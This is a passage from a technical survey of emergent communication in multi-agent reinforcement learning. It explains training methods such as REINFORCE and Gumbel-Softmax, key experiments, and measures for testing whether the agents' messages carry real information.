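- kiru: 0 + (1 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = −0.25

The speaker will now say "bado" for the ball 62 per cent of the time. If the listener follows the same rule, it will point to the ball 62 per cent of the time when it hears "bado". Their success rate rises to about 58 per cent for the ball but falls to 44 per cent for the box, because the speaker still says "bado" for the box half the time. Their overall rate rises from 50 per cent to just under 51.

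If the listener had pointed to the box instead, the speaker's two changes would have had the opposite signs. While the listener is guessing, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the speaker's average update is zero. The agents leave this starting point only because of chance results in the first few games, just as lucky draws get the urn players started in Lewis's game.

Even when the listener already responds differently to different words, the speaker may get only a weak learning signal. If the listener points to the ball 60 per cent of the time after "bado" and 40 per cent after "kiru", the average update to the speaker's score for "bado" is 0.05, but each update moves that score up or down by 0.25. The speaker has to play many games before the signal outweighs the noise, and longer messages require even more.

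### Making the symbol slightly continuous

The other common method, Gumbel-Softmax, separates the random draw from the symbol probabilities. For each symbol k with probability pₖ, the program draws a random number uₖ between 0 and 1, computes gₖ = −log(−log uₖ), and picks the symbol with the largest log pₖ + gₖ. This picks symbol k with probability exactly pₖ, because log pₖ + gₖ equals −log tₖ, where tₖ = (−log uₖ) / pₖ, so the largest sum goes with the smallest tₖ. Each tₖ behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate pₖ, and the chance that a given event happens first is its share of the total rate, which is pₖ because the probabilities sum to 1.

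The randomness now sits in the numbers uₖ, which do not depend on the speaker's weights. Only the step of picking the largest value still blocks the gradient, and a softmax can stand in for it:

wₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a single symbol. Suppose "bado" has probability 0.6 and "kiru" 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The two sums are −0.14 and 0.11, so the program picks "kiru". At τ = 1 the softmax gives a blend of 0.44 "bado" and 0.56 "kiru", and at τ = 0.1 it gives 0.07 and 0.93. At a very low temperature the blend is very close to a single symbol, but there is almost no gradient to learn from.

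A blend can also carry much more information than a symbol, because its exact proportions can convey meaning. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) reports that agents trained on blends lost up to 20 per cent of their success when they had to use real symbols. Havrylov and Titov therefore used the straight-through version, in which the listener receives plain "kiru" but the program computes the speaker's correction as if the listener had received the blend. This correction is slightly wrong, but after 400 updates it pointed in roughly the right direction more than 99 per cent of the time.

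REINFORCE needs only the reward, so each agent can learn from its own experience. Gumbel-Softmax passes gradients from the listener's network back into the speaker's, which violates Van Eecke and Beuls's condition that learning be decentralised.

### The founding experiments

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two methods for training agents to communicate. In RIAL, agents learn from reward. Each has a Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, and treats sending a message as another action. In DIAL, corrections pass from the listener back to the speaker through the communication channel. DIAL uses real numbers as messages during training and rounds them to 0 or 1 afterwards.

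Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on an old riddle. Every day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, into a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only means of communication. A prisoner in the room may announce that everybody has now been there. If this is true, all the prisoners go free; otherwise they all die. The riddle has a hundred prisoners, but the researchers used three or four and limited the number of days. With three, every version of both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. In the strategy they examined, the switch showed from the third day onward whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four, DIAL did best when all the agents used copies of one network, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents without a switch.

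The gap was wider in a game where two agents each saw a handwritten digit, could send one bit at each of four steps, and had to guess the other's digit at the end. DIAL agents invented a binary code for the ten digits, and RIAL agents failed to learn. DIAL's success shows that these networks could use a good code, but learning it required a trainer with access to both agents.

Lazaridou and colleagues used REINFORCE to train separate networks on realistic photographs. The speaker had either an "informed" design, which compares the two pictures feature by feature, or an "agnostic" design, a general network without this built-in comparison. The table shows their results for one kind of picture encoding. Purity is the share of objects that belong to the most common category, such as mammals or weapons, among objects with the same symbol.

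| Speaker | Symbols available | Symbols used | Success (%) | Purity (%) | Purity by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | 58 | 100 | 46 | 19 |
| Informed | 10 | 10 | 100 | 35 | 17 |
| Agnostic | 100 | 2 | 99 | 21 | 6 |
| Agnostic | 10 | 2 | 99 | 20 | 5 |

The two-symbol code succeeded in 99 per cent of games, so the symbol must have depended on how the two pictures compared. Lazaridou and colleagues describe the code as a noisy division into living and non-living things, but no two-way division could by itself succeed in more than about 75 per cent of games. Two random objects fall on the same side of any such division at least half the time, and the listener would then have to guess.

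To encourage more general meanings, they then showed the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of object, such as a Chihuahua for the speaker and a Boston terrier for the listener. Purity rose a little, which they took as the expected effect. But chance-level purity also rose, and the margin over chance grew in only one of the four set-ups they tested both ways.

They had more success by alternating the game with lessons in which the speaker learned the English names of 100 kinds of object. The agents still communicated perfectly, and the symbols began to match their English names. When people saw the speaker's word and two new pictures, they chose the right picture 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Few of these pictures showed anything that the speaker had a name for. For example, it called a stretch of sea "dolphin", and all ten people who judged that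 pair chose correctly.

Havrylov and Titov made the game harder by hiding the other candidates from the speaker, so it could no longer compare the pictures. The listener had to find one photograph among 128, and messages could be up to 14 symbols long from a vocabulary of 10,000. That allows about 10⁵⁶ possible messages, and REINFORCE tries them one at a time. Gumbel-Softmax did better than REINFORCE at every message length except a single symbol, and REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates. In one of the resulting languages, symbol 5747 at the start of a message marked pictures of animals, and a longer message beginning with it marked a type of bear. The same symbol in third position had no clear meaning.

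When Havrylov and Titov trained agents to send messages with the statistics of English, success at picking out the right photograph fell from 96 per cent to 53, the same as for a listener trained on human captions. The comparison puts English at a slight disadvantage, because people didn't write those captions to tell one photograph from 127 others.

Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, put agents in a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, which could require another agent to go to a landmark or look at it. At each time step, an agent could move and utter one of 20 symbols. Mordatch and Abbeel made the world, including its physics, differentiable so that gradients could pass back through every step, using Gumbel-Softmax for the discrete symbols. They also rewarded agents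 for reusing popular symbols and for guessing each other's goals.

The agents developed separate symbols for landmarks, actions and, when there were three agents, the agents themselves. The symbol for "go" usually came first, because the listener could then start towards the middle of the landmarks before it knew which one to visit. When Mordatch and Abbeel removed the symbols, agents that could see each other's gaze pointed by looking, agents that could see only positions led the way, and when the recipient could see and hear nothing, the other agent pushed it to the landmark. The agents used language as one of several ways to affect a partner. But they were copies of a single network, which made agreeing on a vocabulary much easier than it would be among separate learners.

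### Why several learners make the task hard

These games are small, but they combine most of the difficulties of multi-agent reinforcement learning. One is joint exploration, since neither agent gains by being the first to use or respond to a signal. Foerster and colleagues analysed a two-agent game in which the right action depends on a digit that only the speaker sees. Until the agents share a code, wins and losses cancel out, so the speaker in RIAL has nothing to learn from. They do not cancel out in DIAL, because the correction that reaches the speaker depends on what the listener saw and did.

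An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), shows how long agents can take to learn to communicate. In the prisoners' riddle, agents with a switch did no better than agents without one for about 3,500 episodes, and then began to use it. Before they learn to use the switch, agents can earn a fair reward without communicating, for example by waiting until the last day to make the announcement. They can settle for such a strategy and ignore the messages, which is another form of pooling.

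Credit assignment, or working out which action earned a reward, becomes harder as messages get longer. The log probability of a message is the sum of the log probabilities of its symbols, and REINFORCE multiplies every term by the same r − b. If a ten-symbol message succeeds only because of its third symbol, the speaker still becomes more likely to repeat all ten. In the four-bit digit game, the reward also came only after the last bit.

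Foerster and colleagues had to turn off experience replay, a standard technique in which an agent relearns from stored episodes. An agent's partner keeps changing during training, so old episodes no longer reflect how the partner behaves.

Agents that find a working code may still find a mediocre one, as Barrett's pooled urn players did. In another of Foerster and colleagues' games, each agent sees a coloured digit and can send a single bit, which could stand for the colour or for whether the digit is odd or even. Signalling odd or even earns more reward, but the RIAL agents kept switching between poor codes.

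### Ambiguous speakers and badly matched listeners

When a pair fails, the speaker may have sent an ambiguous message, or the listener may have misread a clear one. Rita and colleagues showed that the loss in a reconstruction game splits exactly into these two faults. Let ρ(x | m) be the probability that the listener gives to object x after message m, so that the loss is

L = −E[log ρ(x | m)],

where E is the average over objects and messages. Let ρ*(x | m) be the probability that an ideal listener would give, one that knew the speaker's habits and applied Bayes' theorem. Since log ρ = log ρ* − log(ρ*/ρ),

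L = −E[log ρ*(x | m)] + E[log(ρ*(x | m) / ρ(x | m))].

The part with ρ* alone, the information term, measures how uncertain an ideal listener would remain about the object. It is zero when every message refers to a single object. The part with the ratio, the co-adaptation term, measures how far the real listener is from the ideal one. It is zero when they agree.

In a game with four equally likely objects, suppose the speaker uses one message for each pair of objects. A listener that interprets the messages perfectly gives each object in the pair a probability of 1/2, so the information term of the loss is 1 bit and the co-adaptation term is 0. If the speaker instead uses a different message for each object, but the listener gives the right object a probability of only 1/2, the information term is 0 and the co-adaptation term is 1 bit. The total loss is 1 bit in both cases, so it cannot show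 which agent is at fault.

To measure the terms separately, Rita and colleagues froze the speaker and trained a new listener on its messages until the listener stopped improving. The new listener's loss estimates the information term, and any additional loss for the original listener is the co-adaptation term. They trained their agents on 4,000 of the million objects. The speaker soon had distinct messages for all objects, including those it had never seen, but the co-adaptation term kept falling on the training objects and grew on new ones. The problem was therefore overfitting rather than pooling, since the agents had learned a shared code for the training objects that did not carry over to others.

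Removing the co-adaptation term from the speaker's training lowered accuracy on new objects by 15 percentage points. The speaker needs pressure to be understood, but a listener that has memorised thousands of separate messages puts little pressure on it to develop a regular code. Rita and colleagues therefore replaced the listener with a new one after every update of the speaker, and stopped training each listener once its results on a separate set of objects stopped improving. A fresh listener then recovered 95 per cent of the attributes of new objects from the speaker's messages, compared with 58 per cent in the usual set-up, and the languages were more compositional. With ordinary methods of discouraging memorisation in the listener, the figure was between 64 and 87 per cent.

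The method also worked on photographs. When agents trained on a hundredth of the usual number of pictures of celebrities' faces, it raised their success on new pictures from 39 to 69 per cent. Replacing the listener thousands of times takes a lot of computation, but the result suggests that some of the odd properties of the languages in earlier experiments may have come from standard training practice and not from the game.

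### Agents that do not share a goal

In all the games described so far, both agents want the same thing. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own secret value for each kind of item. They took turns making proposals until one accepted the other's latest offer, and if time ran out neither got anything. In some versions they could see each other's proposals, while in others the proposals were hidden but the agents could exchange strings of symbols with no preset meaning.

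These strings are what economists call cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey by Lazaridou and Baroni, gives its three properties: it costs nothing, it commits the sender to nothing, and the listener cannot check it. Cao and colleagues compared selfish agents, which received only the value of their own items, with prosocial agents, which both received the sum. The table gives the share of the best possible joint value that they achieved:

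| Agents | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents could bargain with visible proposals. In one game the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A asked for three peppers and four cherries, and agent B answered by asking for four peppers and one cherry. If A accepted, A would get 37 points and B would get 35, out of a possible joint total of 77. But selfish agents gained nothing from symbols, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. This is because if saying "I love cherries" got an agent more cherries, it would benefit from saying so in every game, and the message would then carry no information about how much the agent valued cherries.

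Prosocial agents did use the symbols. A separate network that read their messages could identify agent B's secret values 81 per cent of the time, but agent A's only 26 per cent of the time, where chance was 20 per cent. B had become the speaker and A the listener, although the game gave them equal roles. Communicating improved their results only modestly, however, since they already scored 0.95 without it.

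Cao and colleagues conclude that agents need to cooperate for language to emerge, and the survey reports similar failures among selfish agents in other games. Cao and colleagues suspect that their own result depends partly on the agents not remembering earlier games. An agent that remembered a lie could punish it, so messages would no longer be free of consequences. The result therefore applies to selfish agents in single encounters and leaves open what happens among selfish agents with reputations.

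When Cao and colleagues trained an agent with a mixed group of ten partners, a name tag on each partner helped selfish agents find and exploit the prosocial ones. The one group that developed a useful language had no name tags. Cao and colleagues suggest that agents who could recognise a prosocial partner had less need to listen to it.

### Agents that act and talk in turn

Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, object that Mordatch and Abbeel's agents shared one network and learned from gradients passed back through the simulated world, neither of which early humans had. In their Foraging Games, two agents with separate networks move around a five-by-five grid, and each sees only the squares next to it. The grid contains two items with different scores. Each agent can see only one score, and both must pick up the more valuable item at the same time. At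 every step, an agent moves and sends one of four symbols. Each learns only from its own reward, using PPO, which builds on REINFORCE but limits how much the policy can change in one update.

Foerster and colleagues' separate learners had failed with four prisoners, but here separate learners succeeded nearly every time with the partners they had trained with. The table also shows how each agent did with an exact copy of itself, and how often two agents sent the same symbols in the same situation:

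| Training | Same symbols | Success with a partner (%) | Success with its own copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, only with each other | 0.22 | 98.7 | 6.5 |
| Two agents, also with their own copies | 0.60 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Three agents, only with each other | 0.53 | 97.7 | 94.4 |

The two agents that trained only with each other learned two one-way codes, like the agents with separate tables for speaking and listening. They chose the same symbols about as often as expected by chance with four symbols. Playing with copies of themselves fixed this, as did adding a third agent.

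In a second game, the agents had to collect two items in the order in which they had appeared, and could exchange symbols only when standing next to each other. They succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time, and a simple classifier could partly recover from their messages when and where the items had appeared, so they could communicate about things out of sight. Agents could also do without symbols to some extent, because watching which way a partner walks reveals something about what it has seen. On a hard set of cases in the score game, agents succeeded 85 per cent of the time when they could talk but not see each other, 60 per cent when they could see each other but not talk, and 40 per cent when they could do neither.

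In *Emergence of Recursive Language through Bootstrapping and Iterated Learning*, Kumar and Joseph (2025) asked whether agents could place one concept inside another. In their PathFinder game, a speaker guides a listener through a network of six points. The speaker describes each point with up to three words, for direction, distance and colour, and a reward for brevity encourages it to leave out words the listener does not need. If the target is two steps away, the speaker describes the intermediate point and then the target as seen from there. The agents use both training methods, with Gumbel-Softmax between the speaker's choice of concepts and its choice of words, and learning from reward between the speaker and the listener.

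The agents learned to describe one-step routes and then combined these descriptions for two-step routes. Kumar and Joseph call the language recursive because its grammar allows a phrase to be followed by another message of the same form. But they tested only two-phrase messages, which a listener can follow one phrase at a time, like ordinary directions. The agents also received the concepts ready-made. The experiment shows that the agents reused words across steps, but not that they could embed one phrase inside another, as in "the dog the cat bit barked", Kumar and Joseph's own example of recursion. Fewer than 5 per cent of the trials failed, mainly because the agents had too few early successes to learn from.

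### Noisy channels and harder tests

Noise in a communication channel can improve the code that agents learn. Foerster and colleagues added random noise to DIAL's real-valued messages during training. The noise often obscured small differences, such as that between 0.4 and 0.5, so the agents learned to send messages near two well-separated extremes, and rounding these to 0 or 1 after training did little harm. Without noise, the messages clustered around the middle. Foerster and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why human language uses discrete units, though their setup required discrete messages after training anyway.

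Noise that affects individual symbols favours repetition. If each symbol has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, sending it twice cuts the chance of losing both copies to 1 per cent. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) reviews experiments in which agents on noisy channels developed redundant messages, which work as a built-in repair mechanism. But these agents learn how much to repeat based on the noise in training, and repetition does not help when the original message was too vague.

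Samiei and colleagues study what happens when agents face harder games than the ones they trained on. The word "dog" identifies a picture among cars and aeroplanes but not among other breeds of dog. Agents trained with REINFORCE did worse when the test pictures contained two digits or shapes instead of one, and when all the candidates came from the same class. Researchers usually freeze the speaker after training, so it keeps sending messages that were adequate for easier games.

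Samiei and colleagues first have a speaker learn a language by playing the reference game with itself, so it learns to interpret its own messages. The speaker then trains with a listener. When it later meets a hard case, it drafts a message, checks whether it could pick out the topic from that message, and adjusts the part of its network that produces messages until it can. The listener doesn't change and sees only the final message. In their experiments, this consistently improved accuracy, and the speaker used longer messages when a case required them.

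The check is reliable only to the extent that the speaker resembles its listener, and Samiei and colleagues themselves call it an imperfect proxy. It would be useless to agents like the foraging pair, which understood each other's messages almost perfectly but could barely understand their own.

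## How to test whether a message carries information about the world

The foraging pair succeeded in 98.7 per cent of their games together, but this success rate did not reveal that each agent had its own code. A high success rate shows that the listener chose well, but not why. The message may have conveyed what kind of object to look for, or some quirk of the picture that no person would notice. If the listener had other sources of information, the message may have contributed nothing.

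### Agents that communicate about noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both versions of Lazaridou and colleagues' reference game, using the informed speaker and 100 symbols. The two agents saw the same photographs in one version and different photographs of the same kinds of object in the other. They received each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers.

After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the agents lists of random numbers instead. The table shows how often the listener chose correctly, where chance is 50 per cent:

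| Trained on | Same photographs (%) | Different photographs (%) | Noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Random numbers don't depict objects such as dogs or telephones, so the agents did not need objects to communicate. A rule that only compares the candidates, like "the paler one" and "the darker one", works for any two lists. For example, the speaker could say "bado" when the seventh number is larger for the topic than for the other candidate, and "kiru" when it is smaller. The agents seemed to compare in this way, because when Bouchacourt and Baroni made the other noise list the topic, the speaker's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of 1,000 pairs.

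The noise result alone does not show that the agents compared low-level features, because the rule would still work on noise if the seventh number happened to measure how dog-like a picture was. Bouchacourt and Baroni found better evidence in how the agents represented photographs internally. They measured how similar each agent found every pair of test pictures and compared these similarities with those in the original lists. The two agents matched each other almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98) but matched the original lists poorly (0.33). Two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original lists but −0.27 for the speaker, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. If the speaker had been sorting pictures by kind, pictures of the same kind should have become more alike, but they became less alike.

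Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had extracted no concept-level information, which is slightly too strong. Two agents that succeed 83 per cent of the time when they see different photographs must be using something that pictures of one kind have in common, though it could be a typical background.

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) repeated the check with images of random pixels and 128 candidates, so chance was 0.8 per cent. Agents with separate vision networks found the right photograph 91.2 per cent of the time and the right noise image 43.4 per cent. They then trained agents on pictures that were cropped, recoloured and blurred differently for the speaker and the listener. Success on photographs fell to 81.5 per cent and success on noise fell to chance, so the language with the higher success rate on photographs was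 the one that also worked on noise.

The aim is to avoid messages that work like hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it identifies the file without describing it. *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) reports that agents can learn more descriptive codes without human labels if they play the right kinds of game. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) found that their agents did no better than chance on noise, meaning images of random pixels. This is only weak evidence of good meanings. A code for a picture's average colour would also fail on noise, because all such images have nearly the same average colour.

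### Positive signalling and positive listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide communication into two requirements. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. For single messages m and observations o, this means that p(m, o) differs from p(m) p(o) for some pair, or that the same holds for its actions. An agent shows positive listening if some message changes its behaviour:

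‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0,

where π(o, m) is the agent's policy when it observes o and receives m, 0 is an empty message, and the bars measure the distance between the resulting behaviours. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand, since any change counts, including a pointless one.

Most measures of either property use mutual information, which is the number of bits that a message reveals about an action:

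I = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

It is zero when message and action are independent, and 1 bit when the message settles which of two equally likely actions follows. The measures differ in whose action they use and how they estimate p(a, m):

- **Speaker consistency** uses the speaker's own next action, and p(a, m) is the share of all games in which the speaker sends m and then does a. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a rescaled version, which measures how close messages and actions come to a one-to-one match.
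- **Instantaneous coordination** uses the listener's action, again counted over all games.
- **Causal influence of communication** also uses the listener's action, but the experimenter changes the message while holding everything else in the game fixed. Within one game, p(a, m) = π(a | o, m) p(m), where π is the listener's policy and o its observation. The result is an average over games.

A fourth measure, context independence, scores how closely messages and concepts match one to one. For each concept c, let m_c be the message that predicts c most strongly. The score is the average of p(m_c | c) × p(c | m_c) over all concepts. It penalises synonyms. For example, a speaker who calls the ball "bado" half the time and "kiru" the other half gets 0.5 for the ball, even though each word refers only to the ball.

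### A message that predicts an action without causing it

Suppose two agents both see a lamp that is red or green equally often. Each must pull the left lever when it is red and the right lever when it is green. The speaker says "bado" for red and "kiru" for green, then pulls the correct lever. The listener ignores the words and looks at the lamp. The agents succeed in every game, and the words predict both agents' actions perfectly, so speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination are both 1 bit. But if the experimenter keeps the lamp red and changes "bado" to "kiru", the listener still pulls the left lever, so the message's causal influence on the listener is zero.

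Instantaneous coordination can also miss a message that the listener uses. Suppose the speaker picks a lever at random and truthfully announces it, and only the listener sees the lamp, which now shows whether to pull the same lever or the other one. After "bado", the listener pulls each lever in half the games. Over all games, the word and the listener's action look unrelated, although the listener needs the word to choose the correct lever.

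| Game (all values in bits) | Speaker consistency | Instantaneous coordination | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the lamp, and the listener ignores the words | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the listener sees the lamp, and it needs the words | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lowe and colleagues use a case like the second to show that instantaneous coordination can miss listening. They still treat a high value as sufficient evidence of listening, but it isn't sufficient when both agents see the same thing, as in the first game.

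The table weights all messages equally in the causal measure, whereas Lowe and colleagues' algorithm weights each message m by p(m), the probability that the speaker sends it in that particular game. Their weighting fails when the speaker has settled on a code. If the speaker always says "bado" when it sees red, "bado" has probability 1 in a red game, so the formula gives zero however much the listener depends on the word.

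Lowe and colleagues showed that the first kind of case can arise by itself. Two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The payoffs changed at random in every round, and the agents' interests only partly coincided. The researchers measured speaker consistency under four conditions:

| Condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
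| Agents receive random messages in place of the real ones | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The part of the network that picks messages never learns | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for acting and for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The agents' messages predicted their actions just as well when no other agent could receive them. Rewards were also nearly the same, at 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random ones in the smallest game. The messages predicted actions because the same network layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of message. Those layers learned to separate situations by the action each one called for, so even an untrained message output tended to produce different messages for different actions. Using separate networks removed most of the effect.

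There was also almost no measured causal influence. The lowest possible published value is the natural logarithm of the number of messages, not zero, so with four messages, 1.386 means no effect. The average was 1.408 with two actions and exactly at this minimum with eight actions.

High causal influence does not prove that a message carries information about the world, because a listener that obeys a speaker who talks at random would also show it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* nevertheless treats it as enough to establish communication. Lowe and colleagues' measure of causal influence also looks only at the next action, so it misses a message that the listener uses ten steps later.

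Cutting off trained agents' messages is a poor substitute for these tests, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input and performance may drop even if the messages were uninformative. Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second group of agents from scratch without a channel and comparing the two groups' rewards.

### Successful misunderstandings

Agents can pass the tests for signalling, listening and causal influence and still disagree about what their words mean. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) put two agents in separate rooms. The speaker saw a red or green state, and the listener had to open or close a switch. Neither knew which action suited which state, and the speaker never saw what the listener did. They shared only the signal and the reward.

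All 1,000 simulated pairs learned to succeed, but the speaker would have responded to its own signal as the listener did in only 49 per cent of games. In about 40 per cent of pairs the two responses always matched, and in another 40 per cent they never did. In a pair that never matched, the speaker might say "bado" at red and the listener correctly open the switch, though the speaker would have closed it on hearing "bado". Such pairs have two one-way codes, which is possible because each agent has separate tables for speaking and listening.

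A pair with opposite codes loses nothing until it uses the words for something else. A speaker that assumed the listener understood "bado" as it did would wrongly conclude that red calls for closing the switch. The mismatch also caused problems when a third agent joined. The average reward was still only 0.80 out of 1 after 10,000 more games, because most of the pairs with opposite codes never recovered.

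### Whether a message means the same thing each time

A speaker with fewer messages than inputs must use some messages for several inputs. In human languages, things with the same name usually have something in common. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, turn this into a test. A code S is semantically consistent if two random inputs with the same message are, on average, closer together than any two random inputs:

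E[‖x₁ − x₂‖² | S(x₁) = S(x₂)] < E[‖x₁ − x₂‖²].

Researchers used this test to compare the two main training games. For example, two messages could describe four equally common sticks that are 1, 2, 11 and 12 centimetres long. A sensible code uses one message for the short sticks and the other for the long ones, while an odd code groups 1 with 12 and 2 with 11.

In a reconstruction game, the listener has to state the length, and the loss is the squared error. Its best answer is the average length of the sticks that share the message. With the sensible code it answers 1.5 or 11.5, for an average loss of 0.25. With the odd code it always answers 6.5, for a loss of 25.25, which is what it would get with no message at all. In general, the loss that remains with an ideal listener is

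Σₘ P(m) Var(X | m),

the average spread of the inputs that share a message. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that every optimal code is therefore consistent, provided that the speaker is capable of any consistent code.

In a reference game with two candidates drawn independently, an ideal listener errs only if both candidates fit the message and it has to guess. The probability that both fit is

Σₘ P(m)²,

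which depends only on how often the speaker uses each message. Both stick codes use each message half the time, so both succeed in 75 per cent of games. The best code spreads its messages evenly, and it doesn't matter which inputs share one. This helps explain how agents could succeed with codes that also worked on noise. The guarantee for reconstruction depends on the loss measuring distance. If the listener scores only for the probability it gives to the exact input, near misses earn nothing and the guarantee disappears.

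Ben Zion and colleagues then trained neural agents on images of simple shapes and on handwritten digits, with messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. They compared the spread of the pictures that shared a message with the spread after shuffling the pictures among the messages:

| Images | Training game | Right picture found among 41 (%) | Spread below shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 31.6 | 48 |
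| Shapes | Reference | 62.0 | 18 |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 88.0 | 64 |
| Digits | Reference | 78.8 | 31 |

In practice, the reference game produced codes that were less consistent than those from the reconstruction game, but not arbitrary. On shapes, the reference game's code was twice as good at finding the right picture, despite being less consistent. Some of reconstruction's advantage in consistency comes from the test itself, which measures nearly the same thing that reconstruction training reduces.

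The test depends on the distance between inputs reflecting how similar they are in meaning. This is doubtful for raw pixels, and Ben Zion and colleagues instead measured distances between a network's encodings of the pictures. Any code with a separate message for every input also passes the test, even if the messages are random labels. A stricter version also requires inputs with similar messages to be similar, but the group's experiments with it were inconclusive.

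### Extracting meanings automatically

These tests give a score for a whole language, but not a translation of any message. Researchers used to work out translations by hand. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, present a program that looks for rules instead:

1. It groups the pictures by the value of one attribute, such as the shape of the first object, and collects the messages for each group.
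2. It finds the positions where every message in a group has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together, it records them as a combination.
4. It discards positions that have the same symbol in every group, since they distinguish nothing.

In one test, agents described pictures of two shapes in different spatial arrangements. The program found that seven of the ten positions in the messages never changed. The other three carried information about the shapes and whether they were filled, but no pattern corresponded to how the shapes were arranged. This probably helps explain why the pair succeeded only 23.5 per cent of the time. On photographs of people, animals and round objects, agents succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, but similar pictures did not get similar messages. One speaker used a whole string of symbols for skateboarding, and no part of the string had a meaning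 of its own.

Requiring the same symbol in every message is strict for common attributes and lenient for rare ones, because a handful of pictures can share a symbol by chance. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, allow for looser connections. Their program, CSAR, considers every string of symbols f and every set of attributes g, and computes the mutual information between "f occurs in the message" and "g is true of the input":

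I(F; G) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where x is f or its absence, and y is g or its absence. It picks the pair with the highest value, removes that pair from all the messages where it occurs, and repeats. In one language it found that "7, 7" meant "not blue" and "32" meant "circle".

Boldt and Mortensen applied CSAR to five emergent languages and found more synonymy than ambiguity in all of them (2.99 bits against 1.64 in one game with pictures). They expected this, since ambiguity lowers the agents' reward and synonyms do not.

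CSAR was tested on artificial languages and on English because nobody knows the true meanings in an emergent language. From picture captions it learned to pair "cat" with cats and "stop sign" with stop signs, but it also paired "sink" with toothbrushes. Sinks and toothbrushes appear in the same pictures, and a program that uses only correlations can't tell which one the word means. Both programs also need people to list the attributes in advance. If the agents communicate about an unlisted attribute, the programs will miss it or match the message to a listed one that happens to occur with it. Neither program analyzes the listener, so their rules are evidence of positive signalling only.

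### Checks for a claim of emergent communication

| Check | Failure it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same agents from scratch without a channel | The task does not need messages | Messages that replace another way of coordinating, with no gain in reward |
| Send random messages during training and measure speaker consistency again | Messages predict actions only because of the network's design | Whether real messages affect the listener |
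| Change the message and hold the rest of the game fixed | The listener ignores the message | Effects on later actions, and speakers who talk at random |
| Change what the speaker sees and hold the rest fixed | The message does not depend on the world | Which feature of the world it depends on |
| Test on noise | The code works without objects | Codes for colour or background |
| Compare inputs that share a message with a shuffled assignment | Unrelated inputs share a message | Codes with a separate message for every input |
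| Test on new inputs | The agents memorised a label for each training input | Low-level features that new inputs also have |
| Have the speaker interpret its own messages | Two one-way codes | Meanings that both agents share but no person would recognise |
| Extract rules from some messages and predict others | Rules that fit by coincidence | Attributes that nobody listed |

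## What population size, changing roles and newcomers do to a language

A listener can understand several speakers who don't share a language. Suppose agents A and B only speak and agent C only listens. A calls the ball "bado" and the box "kiru", while B calls them "fusemo" and "demoxu". C learns all four words and points to the right object every time. It doesn't need to know who is speaking, because each word has only one meaning. A and B have no reason to adopt each other's words, since they never hear each other and already earn the full reward. They would have to change only if they used the same word for different objects, which is easy to avoid with a large vocabulary. Even two agents that talk only to each other need not share a language, as shown by the pairs that used a different code in each direction.

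Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* that neural populations with permanent speakers and listeners do not settle on a common language. They also built a model whose agents do settle on one.

### One network for both roles

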